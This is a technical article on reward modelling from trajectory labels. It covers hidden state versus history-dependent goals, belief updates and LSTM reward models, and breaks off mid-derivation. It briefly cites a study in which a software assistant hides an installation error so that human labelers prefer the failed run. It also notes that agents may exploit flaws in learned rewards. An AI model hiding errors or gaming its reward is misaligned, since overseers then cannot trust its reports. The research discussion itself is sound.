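# Hidden State or History-Dependent Goals: Why a Reward Model Learned from Labels May Need Memory

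## How reward models learn from trajectory labels, and two reasons they may need memory

A reward model is a function trained to score an agent's behaviour in a way that matches a labeler's judgements. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, and the labeler may be a person or another program. Reinforcement learning improves an agent by trial and error, using a numerical score that the agent tries to increase. Engineers build reward models because for many tasks nobody knows how to write a formula for that score. For example, it is hard to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, though most people can recognise one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to watch pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. A neural network learned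 to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the network's scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time.

The method has since spread widely. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 methods in robotics alone that use large pretrained models to judge behaviour. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, a software engineering paper, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a language model compare its own attempts at fixing a bug and train on the results.

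A reward model sometimes needs memory of earlier events to predict the labels well, for either of two reasons. Its input may leave out part of the world that mattered to the labeler, and earlier events can provide evidence about that missing part. Or the labeler may care about the order of events itself, in which case even a complete description of the present would not be enough.

### From labels to a fitted model

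A trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ is a step-by-step record in which $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the agent's action. A trajectory label is a single judgement of the whole trajectory or a segment of it. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "cardinal" labels, such as a score or a thumbs-up for one trajectory, from "dueling" labels, which give a preference between two. The return $G(\tau)$ is the value the labeler puts on a trajectory, and $\hat G(\tau)$ is the reward model's estimate of it.

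With scores the fitting is ordinary regression. One adjusts the reward model to make the squared error as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \big(G(\tau_i) - \hat G(\tau_i)\big)^2 .$$

Comparisons need one more ingredient, a guess about how a difference in value turns into a choice. The standard guess is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{e^{\hat G(\tau^1)}}{e^{\hat G(\tau^1)} + e^{\hat G(\tau^2)}} .$$

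If the two estimates are equal, each trajectory has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the trajectory with the higher estimate a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Fitting means choosing the reward model that makes the labeler's actual choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over those choices. Labelers sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that a given answer was random.

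The formula uses only differences between returns. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the consequence that, if the labeler sees everything and chooses by this rule, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every trajectory up to one shared constant. They do not in general determine the reward of each step. Because the label covers the whole trajectory, the reward model has to infer which steps deserve credit.

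### The usual assumption

Nothing so far requires a trajectory's value to break up into steps. For chatbots it often doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a small extra layer turns a language model's final internal state into one number for the whole reply. Wu and colleagues likewise fit one Bradley–Terry score to each complete coding run. An agent that acts over hundreds of steps learns more easily from a reward at every step, though, and here most work makes a strong assumption:

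$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t).$$

A reward of this form is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. Under this assumption, the labeler judges each step separately and adds up the results, so reordering the steps of a trajectory doesn't change the total.

The well-known dispute over whether people judge segments by summed reward is separate from the question of memory. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that people compare segments by regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available, and found that this predicted human choices better than summed reward did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example of two segments that each collect a reward of −2, but one has lower regret. Each action's shortfall depends only on the current state and action, and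 a labeler who judges by regret adds up these shortfalls, so a reward model needs no memory to imitate that labeler.

"Markovian" is also unclear unless we specify what the state contains. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the Markov property a restriction "not on the decision process, but on the state", and *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) makes the same point about models and the systems they describe. The property can fail for state transitions or for rewards. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot whose state is its current camera image cannot tell how fast it is moving, so identical images can lead to different next states. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) studies failures in the reward, where the task depends on which items the agent has visited, but an image shows only which item it is standing on now.

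In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent earns a reward for going to the coffee machine and then to the office, so its position on the grid is not enough to determine whether the reward is due. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that should bring coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the reward is non-Markovian, and a robot that ignores this may learn to make coffee always or never. Adding one variable, "order received and not yet served", makes the reward Markovian without changing the task. Whether a reward is non-Markovian therefore depends on how the state is described, and that description has to be named. For example, a reward can be non-Markovian in the robot's position but Markovian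 in the physical state.

### Three viewpoints that are easy to merge

Much of the confusion in this area comes from letting a single symbol, $s$, stand for three different things.

One is the physical state: everything about the world now that affects what can happen next, or that someone could check by inspecting the world now. From here on $s_t$ means this and nothing else. Another is what the labeler sees, $v_t$, which may be a video, a log file or the robot itself. The last is the observation $o_t$, the part of the physical state that the reward model receives at one step. (The agent has a view of its own as well, which need not match any of these.)

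The labeler, the reward model and the agent can each lack information. Lang and colleagues study a labeler who sees only part of the state. In their example, a software assistant hides an error message during a failed installation, so the person reading the log sees no error and may prefer that run to an honest one. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies the opposite case, where the labels depend on features of the state that the reward model never receives. In the coding experiments of Wu and colleagues, the labeler has a reference solution that the agent never gets, but it reads a shortened record, with long tool outputs cut off and the agent's reasoning removed. Kausik and colleagues let everyone observe the state, but their labeler has a hidden mood that shifts while reading, from amusement at one sentence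 to frustration two sentences later.

All of these papers can fairly be described as dealing with partial observability, where observations omit part of the physical state (or, for Kausik and colleagues, part of the labeler's state). The term is useful only if one specifies whose observations are meant.

Robot reward models differ in what they receive. Some get a single camera frame, some a before-and-after pair, and some the whole run from several cameras. Liang and colleagues point out that this input limits what a score can establish. One frame can show whether the scene is compatible with the goal, but showing the direction of change requires a pair. They tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots, and none indicated that the view needed to settle the question was missing.

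### The two causes, defined

Suppose a reward model that scores each step from $(o_t, a_t)$ alone cannot reproduce the labels, and noise is not to blame.

The cause is missing state if some function $R$ of the physical state and action satisfies $G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t)$ for every trajectory that could occur, but no function of the observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ does the same. The labeler's goal is then Markovian in the physical state, but the reward model receives too little of that state.

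If no such $R$ exists, the cause is a sequence-dependent objective. Even a reward model given every fact about the present world would fail to capture the goal, because the goal itself is non-Markovian. The labeler's preference memory is the part of the past that still affects what the labeler wants once the physical state is known.

Both definitions assume, by convention, that the labeler's mind is not part of the physical state. If it were, a labeler's memory of what happened would be part of the current state. Every objective that depends on the order of events would then count as a case of missing state, and the distinction would disappear by definition. Some people think it should, but the convention keeps the question open. The two causes can also occur together, since a labeler may care about the order of events and also see things that the reward model isn't given.

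The technical remedy looks the same in either case. One gives the reward model a memory $h$, which it updates at every step:

$$\hat G(\tau) = \sum_t \hat R(o_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, o_t, a_t).$$

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, learn $\hat R$ and the update rule $\delta$ together from scores given to whole trajectories. In principle $h$ could be the entire history. But *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. People therefore look for something smaller. The idea of using memory dates from the start of the modern method, when Christiano and colleagues suggested in a footnote using a recurrent network (one that carries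 information forward from step to step) for environments where observations leave out part of the state.

### The key and the treasure

A small example, adapted from a task by Early and colleagues, illustrates the difference. A robot moves around a room that contains a key zone and a treasure zone. It earns credit for reaching the treasure only if it has already visited the key zone. The reward model receives only the robot's position.

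A labeler might judge this way for either of two reasons. On reading A, the labeler cares whether the robot holds the key, which it picks up when it enters the key zone. Whether the robot holds the key is a physical fact that the input omits. On reading B, the labeler wants the robot to visit the key zone first, whatever it holds, perhaps as a safety check or a courtesy to whoever works there.

A smaller version of the room has three places: a corridor C in the middle, the key zone K on one side and the treasure T on the other. Each arrival at T earns 1 if the labeler's condition holds and 0 otherwise.

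| Run | Holds the key at T? | Visited K before T? | Label on reading A | Label on reading B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, K, C, T, C | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| C, T, C, K, C | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| C, T, C | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| C, T, C, K, C, T, C | no, then yes | no, then yes | 1 | 1 |

The top two runs show why the reward model needs memory. They contain the same positions and moves in a different order, so any model that sums rewards over positions and actions gives both the same total, $x$. Their labels are 1 and 0, so the squared error $(1-x)^2 + x^2$ is smallest at $x = \tfrac12$, where it is still one half. On comparisons between the two runs, Bradley–Terry gives each a probability of one half of being preferred. More data would not help, but one bit of memory solves the problem. The bit starts at 0 and switches to 1 when the run enters K, and the model gives a reward of 1 at T if the bit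 is 1.

That bit represents the key on reading A and the visit on reading B. The formula, the labels and the fit are the same on both readings. On reading A, it also doesn't matter whether the labeler saw the key or inferred it from the visit, because in these runs the inference is always right. A designer whose model predicts all four labels perfectly can therefore conclude that history matters, but not why.

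The two readings disagree only about runs that nobody has recorded, which is why the definitions cover every trajectory that could occur. They disagree, for example, if someone has taken the key away beforehand, the labeler knows this, and a visit to the key zone leaves no trace. Under reading A, every run then earns 0, and a reward on the physical state ("at T and holding the key") still gets every label right. Under reading B, the run C, K, C, T, C still earns 1, although the robot reaches the treasure in the same physical state as it would have without the detour.

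On reading B, no reward on the physical state can express the objective, even if the reward also depends on time. Suppose the robot has two time slots of equal length, each starting and ending in the corridor, and consider four runs: key zone then treasure, key zone then waiting, waiting then treasure, and waiting twice. On reading B they earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. Any sum of step-by-step rewards, timed or untimed, gives a total for each slot and adds the two. The first and fourth runs together contain the same activities in the same slots as the second and third, so both pairs would have the same combined reward. But on reading B the first pair earns 1 and the second earns 0, so the objective is sequence-dependent in the strict sense.

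### Where the views divide

Researchers have taken three positions on why a reward model may need memory. Early and colleagues hold that there is no need to choose between hidden state and history-dependent goals, since the learning problem is mathematically the same. A second view attributes the need for history to missing state. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, work out that case, in which two histories can end in the same observation but support different conclusions about the hidden state, and therefore different expected rewards. The third view is that some objectives depend on the sequence of events even when the whole physical state is visible. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* derives such rewards by combining goals that discount the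 future at different rates.

The two readings differ on whether people's labels still depend on the past once the physical state is known. The table above can't settle this because it fits both readings, and a larger table of the same sort would too. The difference matters because a designer who mistakes reading B for reading A might give the robot a key at the door and so teach it to skip the visit that the labeler wanted.

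## The view that the two causes need not be separated

A designer who only wants to predict labels need not choose between the two readings of the key and the treasure, and Early and colleagues explicitly do not. They assume that the labeler's return has the same form as the reward model with memory, $G(\tau) = \sum_t R(o_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$, where $\delta$ updates $h$ at each step from a fixed starting value $h_0$. (They write $s$ for $o$, because they use "state" to mean only what the reward model receives.) The hidden variable $h$ may be a feature of the world that the labeler can detect and the input omits, or a feature of the labeler's psychology, such as a mood or a wish to see things done in a certain order. In an appendix they call the choice between these framings "a matter of taste", because the mathematical problem is the same.

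Proponents of this view argue that, from the agent's side, a person who scores its behaviour is part of the environment, even if that person never intervenes. The agent encounters the hidden bit only through the score, whether the bit is stored in a gripper or in the person's mind. Defining the labeler's mind as outside the physical state would block this argument, but it wouldn't show that the distinction matters.

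In some of their examples, the choice between the two causes seems to make no practical difference. Suppose a reward model learns from judges' scores for a gymnastics routine. The score for each movement depends on which manoeuvre is under way. Judges can see when one manoeuvre ends and the next begins, but nobody can write down an exact rule for it. A designer could treat "the somersault is finished" as a fact about the gymnast or about the judge, and the code would be the same. Their other examples depend more on the state of a person's mind. One is a household robot whose owner's mood varies from day to day, and another is a holiday planner trained on star ratings that give extra weight to the best moment and the last one.

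### From history to state and back

The claim that the problem is the same has a proof, which runs in two directions.

Suppose a labeler's reward at step $t$ is an arbitrary function $r(H_t)$ of the record so far, $H_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t, a_t)$. If the memory is the record itself, $h_{t+1} = H_t$, then $\delta$ appends the latest observation and action at each step. The reward at step $t$ then depends only on $h_{t+1}$, so it is Markovian in the pair $(o, h)$. This is the crudest form of state augmentation. It works even for a labeler who has no step-by-step rewards in mind. If $G(H_t)$ is the value that labeler would give a run that stopped at step $t$, and an empty run is worth 0, then the rewards $r(H_t) = G(H_t) - G(H_{t-1})$ add up to the value of the whole run.

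Storing the whole history is wasteful. Two histories can share one memory value if every possible continuation would earn the same rewards after either. In the key room, all histories that include a visit to K can share one value and all those that don't can share another, so one bit of memory is enough.

Planning researchers worked this out in the 1990s. In 1996 Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove showed how to reward behaviour that extends over time by automatically converting the problem into one with Markovian rewards. The designer describes the behaviour in a temporal logic, with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since", and an algorithm determines which histories the state must distinguish. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) does the same by adding variables to the state description. Together with the current state,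 these variables must determine whether the reward is due, and one must be able to update each of them from values at the previous step. Suppose a delivery earns a reward if it comes within five steps of an order. The variable "an order came within the last five steps" determines whether the reward is due, but one can't update it without knowing whether the order is about to expire, so the state needs further variables for the shorter delays.

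In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) give the conditions under which the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original. Each enlarged state is a copy of an original state, tagged with some history. The copies have the same actions and transition probabilities as the originals, and the reward at a copy equals the reward the original problem gives for that history. In their example, a condition is false in one state and true in another, and there is a reward only the first time it becomes true. From the "false" state, one action makes the condition true with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5. The enlarged problem has two copies of each state, and only the copy for "true, for the first time" has a reward. The probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.5 in both copies of the "false" state. A policy that depends only on the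 current copy corresponds to a history-dependent policy in the original problem, and the two have the same expected value.

A reward machine represents such a memory as a finite-state automaton, which changes state when certain events occur and outputs rewards accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again. In the paper's example, an agent finds equipment, then either gold or platinum, and at the marketplace receives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. The automaton's state after the gold mine might represent where the agent has been or what is in its bag, and the transitions and rewards are the same under either interpretation.

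Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, present a learning method that does not distinguish between the two causes. They look for conflicts in recorded data, cases where the same observed state, action and next state had different rewards. Their algorithm searches for the smallest automaton that removes every conflict, starting with two states and adding one whenever the search fails. They say that the automaton captures "hidden or historical features".

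The other direction starts from a hidden variable $u_t$, possibly random, that affects the reward $r(o_t, u_t, a_t)$. Average the reward over what $u_t$ might be, given the observed history:

$$\bar r(H_t) = \sum_u P(u_t = u \mid H_t)\, r(o_t, u, a_t).$$

The right-hand side depends only on $H_t$, so it turns a reward on hidden state into a reward on history. Any policy that chooses actions from the observed history alone has the same expected return under $\bar r$ as under $r$, because averaging $\bar r$ over histories gives the same total as averaging $r$ over histories and hidden values together.

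Kausik and colleagues prove this for a hidden state inside the labeler. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) uses the same weighted average for a hidden state of the environment, with the belief as the weights, as do Zolnouri and Cayci. Toro Icarte and colleagues also show that a finite automaton can track an agent's beliefs if the agent can reach only finitely many of them. The algebra is the same whether the hidden variable is in a person or in the world, which is probably the best evidence for the view of Early and colleagues.

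The averaging is exact for scores fitted by squared error, but it can give the wrong probabilities for comparisons. Suppose one run beats another by 4 points if a hidden switch is on and ties with it if the switch is off, and the two cases are equally likely. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeler who sees the switch chooses the better run 98% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, or 74% overall. Applying the formula to the average lead of 2 points gives 88% instead. The choice probability is still a function of the two observed histories, but it differs from the one computed from the averaged returns. Either of two features of Early and colleagues' setup is enough to avoid this problem. Their labels are scores, and their $h$ has a fixed start and a deterministic update, so the history determines it exactly and there is nothing to average.

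### A variable that only watches

In the appendix where they call the choice a matter of taste, Early and colleagues also restrict $h$. Past observations and actions may change $h$, but $h$ must not causally influence later states. They describe a secondary system that "spectates" on the environment without intervening. Such a hidden variable, which events change and which affects reward but not later observations, is a spectator variable.

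The restriction excludes most problems that people usually call partially observable. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) notes that a process can be non-Markovian in its rewards, its transitions or both. A spectator variable makes only the rewards non-Markovian. In a general partially observable problem, the hidden state also affects what the agent will see next, so the transitions between observations depend on history too.

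In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent moves between three rooms and a hallway and sees only the room or hallway it is in. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. Predicting the reward takes no memory, because it is 1 when the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise. A trivial reward machine therefore predicts every reward correctly but is useless to the agent, which needs to remember that it has pressed the button and that the green room was empty. An automaton that keeps all the relevant information needs four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms with the agent not knowing which, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

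Early and colleagues train their memory on labels alone and then add it to the agent's observations. In the cookie rooms, that memory would have nothing to learn from the labels. But if the hidden variable is a spectator, the observations are Markovian by themselves, and the agent needs only a memory that accounts for the rewards. An ordinary learning algorithm can then treat $(o, h)$ as a complete state.

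A spectator variable also makes it easier to assign credit within a run. If the key opened a door, seeing the robot beyond the door at step 50 would be evidence that it held the key at step 20, but a memory that processes the run in order would already have scored step 20. With a spectator variable this problem doesn't arise, because later observations carry no extra information about earlier values of $h$.

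Either framing works for spectator variables, but many of the omitted physical facts that one would want to call missing state are not spectators. When a person scores a finished recording, their feelings are a spectator variable because they cannot change the recording. Physical objects usually affect more than the reward. In the simulator of Early and colleagues, the key is a number that multiplies the reward, and nothing else depends on it. Real keys open doors, and a robot with a flat battery stops moving. Even their household robot example does not clearly meet the condition, because an owner in a bad mood will probably speak and act differently, and the robot will observe that.

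### What the recurrent models learned

To fit $R$ and $\delta$ together, Early and colleagues borrow from multiple instance learning, where each training example is a bag of items and only the bag has a label. Here the bag is a trajectory, the items are its steps and the label is the return. Their networks use an LSTM, a recurrent network with adjustable gates that control what it keeps from one step to the next. They compared four designs:

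- a baseline without memory, which scores each step separately and adds up the scores;
- an LSTM that reads the whole run and outputs a single return at the end;
- an LSTM that outputs a reward at every step, with the return as their sum;
- the same design with a direct connection from the current observation and action to the reward output, so that the memory needs to carry only what happened earlier.

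A toy experiment isolates the effect of hiding one bit. In the Toggle Switch dataset, each step shows a number and the position of a switch, and the reward is the number if the switch is on and 0 otherwise. In Push Switch, a switch also controls the reward, but each step shows only the number and whether someone has just pressed a button that flips the switch. A model therefore has to work out the switch's position from past presses. On Toggle Switch, the memoryless model had a mean squared error of 0.030 in its predicted returns. On Push Switch, its error rose to 3.337, against 0.140 for the LSTM with the direct connection.

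The toy result fits well with the view that the two causes need not be separated, because a labeler whose taste reversed with every press would have produced the same Push Switch data as a real switch. It also shows that one can conclude little about a goal from the need for memory alone, since deleting a column from the input was enough to create that need.

The five main tasks are larger. Four take place in a two-dimensional room with a treasure zone, where runs last 100 steps and the reward model receives only the agent's position. The fifth modifies Lunar Lander, a standard simulated landing task, so that the craft must spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off again and hover. Each room task used 5,000 random runs, chosen to cover a wide range of outcomes, and Lunar Lander used 9,762 existing runs from agents in training. A program supplied every label. The table gives mean squared errors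 for the memoryless baseline and for the LSTM with the direct connection, which did best on average.

| Task | What the input leaves out | Return error without memory | Return error with memory | Step-reward error without memory | Step-reward error with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | The time; the treasure costs 1 per step until step 50, then pays 1 | 130.8 | 0.605 | 0.217 | 0.073 |
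| Moving | The current place of a treasure zone that slides left and right | 22.24 | 5.307 | 0.068 | 0.026 |
| Key | Whether the agent has entered the key zone | 7.764 | 0.391 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Charger | The charge built up in a charging zone | 7.783 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander | The number of steps spent on the pad | 2.297 | 0.501 | 7.484 | 7.365 |

Lunar Lander uses its own scales, so its figures can be compared only with each other. They also come from the better half of the ten models trained, because some models with memory got stuck early in training at an error of about 2.1.

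The same network fits tasks with either cause, without being told which one applies. Most people would call the sliding treasure zone in Moving a fact about the world, while "land, wait, then take off again" in Lunar Lander sounds much more like an instruction about the order of events. Memory cut the return error in every task, by a factor of about four in these two and more than 200 in Timer.

On Lunar Lander, memory reduced the return error by more than three quarters but left the step-reward error almost unchanged. The LSTM that outputs a single return had the lowest return error on Key (0.360) and Lunar Lander (0.416). Its step rewards were calculated by subtracting its estimate for each partial run from the next, as in the derivation above. On Timer, these step rewards had an error of 101.8, against 0.217 for the model with no memory. Models can therefore predict similar returns for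 whole runs but very different rewards for the steps within them, even when the designer knows that a simple hidden variable generated the labels.

Agents trained with the learned rewards and the learned memory performed nearly as well as agents given the true reward and the true hidden variable. On Timer and Lunar Lander they performed better, and the authors suggest that the learned memory is easier for an agent to use than the true hidden variable. For Lunar Lander, they add that the learned reward may also have guided the agent better than the true one. Agents given the true reward but not the hidden variable did poorly. The models also tolerated errors in the labels. When the authors randomly swapped labels between runs, the best model generally did better than the memoryless model did on clean data until at least 30% of the labels were swapped.

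Programs produced all the labels in these experiments. The authors cite cost as the reason and leave human labels to future work, noting that people find comparisons easier than numerical scores and would provide fewer, noisier labels. Each labelling program is also an instance of the formula the models assume, with $h$ as a variable in the code. The experiments therefore show that an LSTM can recover such a variable, but not that human judgements contain one.

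### How far the equivalence reaches

The argument is correct as a claim about fitting. If two accounts of the labeler predict the same average score for every observed history, they have the same squared error on every dataset, and a designer who only needs to predict scores has no reason to choose between them. This holds when the environment and the labeler stay the same and the runs are produced by a person or system that acts only on the observed history.

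The two accounts differ when the environment changes, because the update rule $\delta$ means something different in each. Suppose someone moves the key to a shelf across the room. If the labeler cares about holding the key, $\delta$ describes how robots come to hold keys, and it should now switch the bit at the new shelf. If the labeler wants a visit to the old zone, $\delta$ is part of the goal and should stay the same. The learned network contains one $\delta$ and no indication of which kind it is. State augmentation doesn't distinguish the two either. The bit that Thiébaux and colleagues add records the past by construction, so nobody can steal or copy it as they could a key.

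Optimisation is a less clear case. If the averaged reward $\bar r$ were exactly right for every history, training an agent on it in the same environment would do no harm, since every policy that acts on the observed history would keep its expected return. But a learned reward is only reliable on the kinds of runs it was trained on. Early and colleagues found such a failure when they tested their Key model on hand-made runs. In one, the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there. The correct return is 0, but the model's memory gradually drifted into the region that represents having the key. They suspect the training data was the cause. They had made sure to include runs that reached the treasure with the key, but not runs that reached it without, so a long stay at the treasure nearly always meant the agent had the key. An agent trained on this model might learn to skip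 the key and wait at the treasure.

The source of the recorded runs matters too. Suppose the key is missing in half the rooms, and a human operator who can see this heads for the treasure only when the robot's gripper holds the key. In those recordings, every visit to K followed by T earns 1. An agent that sees only positions then copies the route in every room. It earns 1 half the time if the labeler cares about the key, and every time if the labeler cares about the visit. The environment is the same as in the recordings, but the operator's decisions carried information about the key and the agent's do not.

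Early and colleagues nearly concede a related point in a footnote. When $h$ represents a bias in how people remember an experience, they ask whether an agent should exploit the bias or serve the person's unbiased preferences. For example, a holiday planner that maximised star ratings might neglect most of the week in favour of one spectacular day and a good last evening. They leave the question to others, but add that the reward model should include the bias either way. That is reasonable advice for prediction, but the question makes sense only once we have decided that $h$ is in the labeler's head, since nobody would treat a key as a bias to correct.

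The equivalence also does not cover information in the labels that is missing from the history. Suppose the key is missing in one room out of five, and only the labeler can see this. The run C, K, C, T, C earns 1 in 80% of rooms and 0 in the rest. The best prediction from positions alone is 0.8, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.16 however much memory the model has. A camera on the gripper would remove the error. If instead the labeler wanted the visit and gave the wrong score one time in five, these runs would have the same labels and the same error, but the camera would make no difference. The formula that Early and colleagues use excludes such cases because it makes $h$ a fixed function of past observations and actions, but their informal description, an external feature that the person can detect and the input omits, allows them.

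## The view that missing state explains the need for history

On the second view, the labeler's goal concerns the state of the world at each moment, and history matters only because the reward model's input leaves out part of the present state. A doctor similarly asks about last week to find out what is wrong with the patient today. This position is bolder than that of Early and colleagues because it specifies that the memory should contain a belief, which is the probability distribution over the physical state given the observed history.

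### A belief as memory

Computing a belief takes a model of the world. Let $P(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $\Phi(o \mid s)$ be the probability of observing $o$ in state $s$. If the current belief is $b_t$, then after action $a_t$ and observation $o_{t+1}$ the new belief is

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\Phi(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}{\sum_x \Phi(o_{t+1} \mid x) \sum_s P(x \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)} .$$

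The sum in the numerator predicts where the world has moved since the last step. The factor $\Phi$ then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward model scores each step by its expected reward under the belief:

$$r(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\, R(s, a).$$

In this version of the key room, the labeler cares whether the robot holds the key at the treasure. The gripper now picks up the key on only 60% of visits to K, and the corridor now has a floor scale with a warning light. The light comes on in 90% of crossings with the key and 20% of crossings without it. The reward model receives the robot's position and whether the light is on.

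Two runs go from K through C to T. In one the light comes on, and in the other it stays off. The probability that the robot holds the key is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4} \approx 0.87 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 0.16 .$$

Arriving at T reveals nothing new about the key, so these beliefs don't change. The current observation is "at T" in both runs, but the expected reward is 0.87 in one and 0.16 in the other. A model without memory has to predict the same reward for both. Its best prediction is 0.6, which gives a mean squared error of 0.24 over many such runs if the labeler can see the gripper. Predicting from the belief instead reduces the error to 0.12.

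No other use of the same record would do better. Zolnouri and Cayci rely here on a result from the 1960s. The belief keeps all the information in the history about the hidden state, so a memory can discard the rest.

A belief also has practical advantages over a memory learned from labels alone. $P$ and $\Phi$ describe the world, so a designer can estimate them from unlabelled recordings. If someone moves the key to another shelf, the designer knows to change $P$ and keep $R$.

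The derivation assumes from the start that the reward is a function $R(s,a)$ of the physical state, so it does not show that labelers' goals have that form.

### When the model of the world is wrong

Zolnouri and Cayci study a designer who has to learn $P$ and $\Phi$ from data and gets them slightly wrong. The true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. The designer first fits the world model to recorded observations and actions by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and refitting the model to those estimates. The designer then runs the belief update along every labelled trajectory, adds up the expected features, and fits the reward weights to Bradley–Terry comparisons.

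Each belief builds on the one before, so errors can accumulate. A wrong model adds a new error at every step, and the update can magnify old ones. To bound the damage, Zolnouri and Cayci use two overlap coefficients. For $\kappa_P$, one takes the two states whose futures differ most under the same action and measures how far their next-state distributions overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The coefficient $\kappa_\Phi$ measures the same thing for the observations that two states produce. The stability condition is

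$$\alpha = (1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1 .$$

If it holds, the expected belief error at step $t$ is at most $\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}$ times the error that the wrong model adds in one step. In a four-state example from the paper, $\kappa_P$ is 0.71 and $\kappa_\Phi$ is 0.32, so $\alpha$ is about 0.88. The expected belief error stays below about eight and a half times the one-step error, no matter how long the run is.

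In effect, the condition requires the influence of earlier states to fade, which does not happen in the key room. Whether the robot has the key never changes in the corridor, so the futures with and without the key have no overlap, $\kappa_P$ is 0, and $\alpha$ cannot fall below 1. Even if the robot dropped the key at one step in ten, $\kappa_P$ for the key would be only 0.1. With the corridor light, whose $\kappa_\Phi$ is 0.3, $\alpha$ would then be about 2.8.

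The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict for nearly deterministic worlds. The guarantee therefore may not hold where a reward model needs a long memory to track lasting facts, such as a held key or a locked door. In a world where the effects of events fade quickly, the model hardly needs a long memory.

Their main theorem splits the error in the learned reward weights into three parts. For trajectories of a fixed length, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

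$$\underbrace{\sqrt{d/N}}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\epsilon/\sqrt{\zeta}}_{\text{world model}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\zeta}}_{\text{regularisation}} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of reward features, $N$ the number of comparisons and $\epsilon$ a bound on the average belief error. The quantity $\zeta$ is the strength of the regularisation, a term that keeps the estimate stable when the trajectories hardly differ in some feature. Raising $\zeta$ shrinks the middle term but enlarges the last. Zolnouri and Cayci set it roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, so that both terms shrink like $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

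More comparisons reduce only the sampling error. Once $N$ is of the order of $1/\epsilon$, further labels do little to tighten the bound, and improving the world model would help more. Cutting the belief error to a quarter halves the remaining error in the bound. One of the constants grows exponentially with the length of the trajectories, so the result is more useful for seeing how the errors trade off than for predicting their size. The accompanying experiments use synthetic data rather than human labels.

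Kausik and colleagues place the hidden state inside the labeler. Zolnouri and Cayci contrast this with their own setting, where the environment is hidden and the agent never receives its rewards. But their motivating example is a language model talking with a user, whose beliefs, goals and feelings are part of the hidden state. If the same user supplies the labels, the hidden variable is inside the labeler. Under the convention that the labeler's mind is not part of the physical state, that case belongs with the labeler moods that Kausik and colleagues study.

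### Evidence that arrives after the event

A belief computed during a run leaves out later evidence, such as the opened door in the earlier example, which a person labeling the finished recording has seen. Suppose the light stays off, the robot reaches the treasure, and it then opens a chest that only the key can open. The belief at T was 0.16, so the belief rewards add up to 0.16. A labeler who has watched the whole recording knows the robot had the key and scores the run 1.

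To predict such labels, one needs the probability of each past state given the entire record, known as a smoothed belief:

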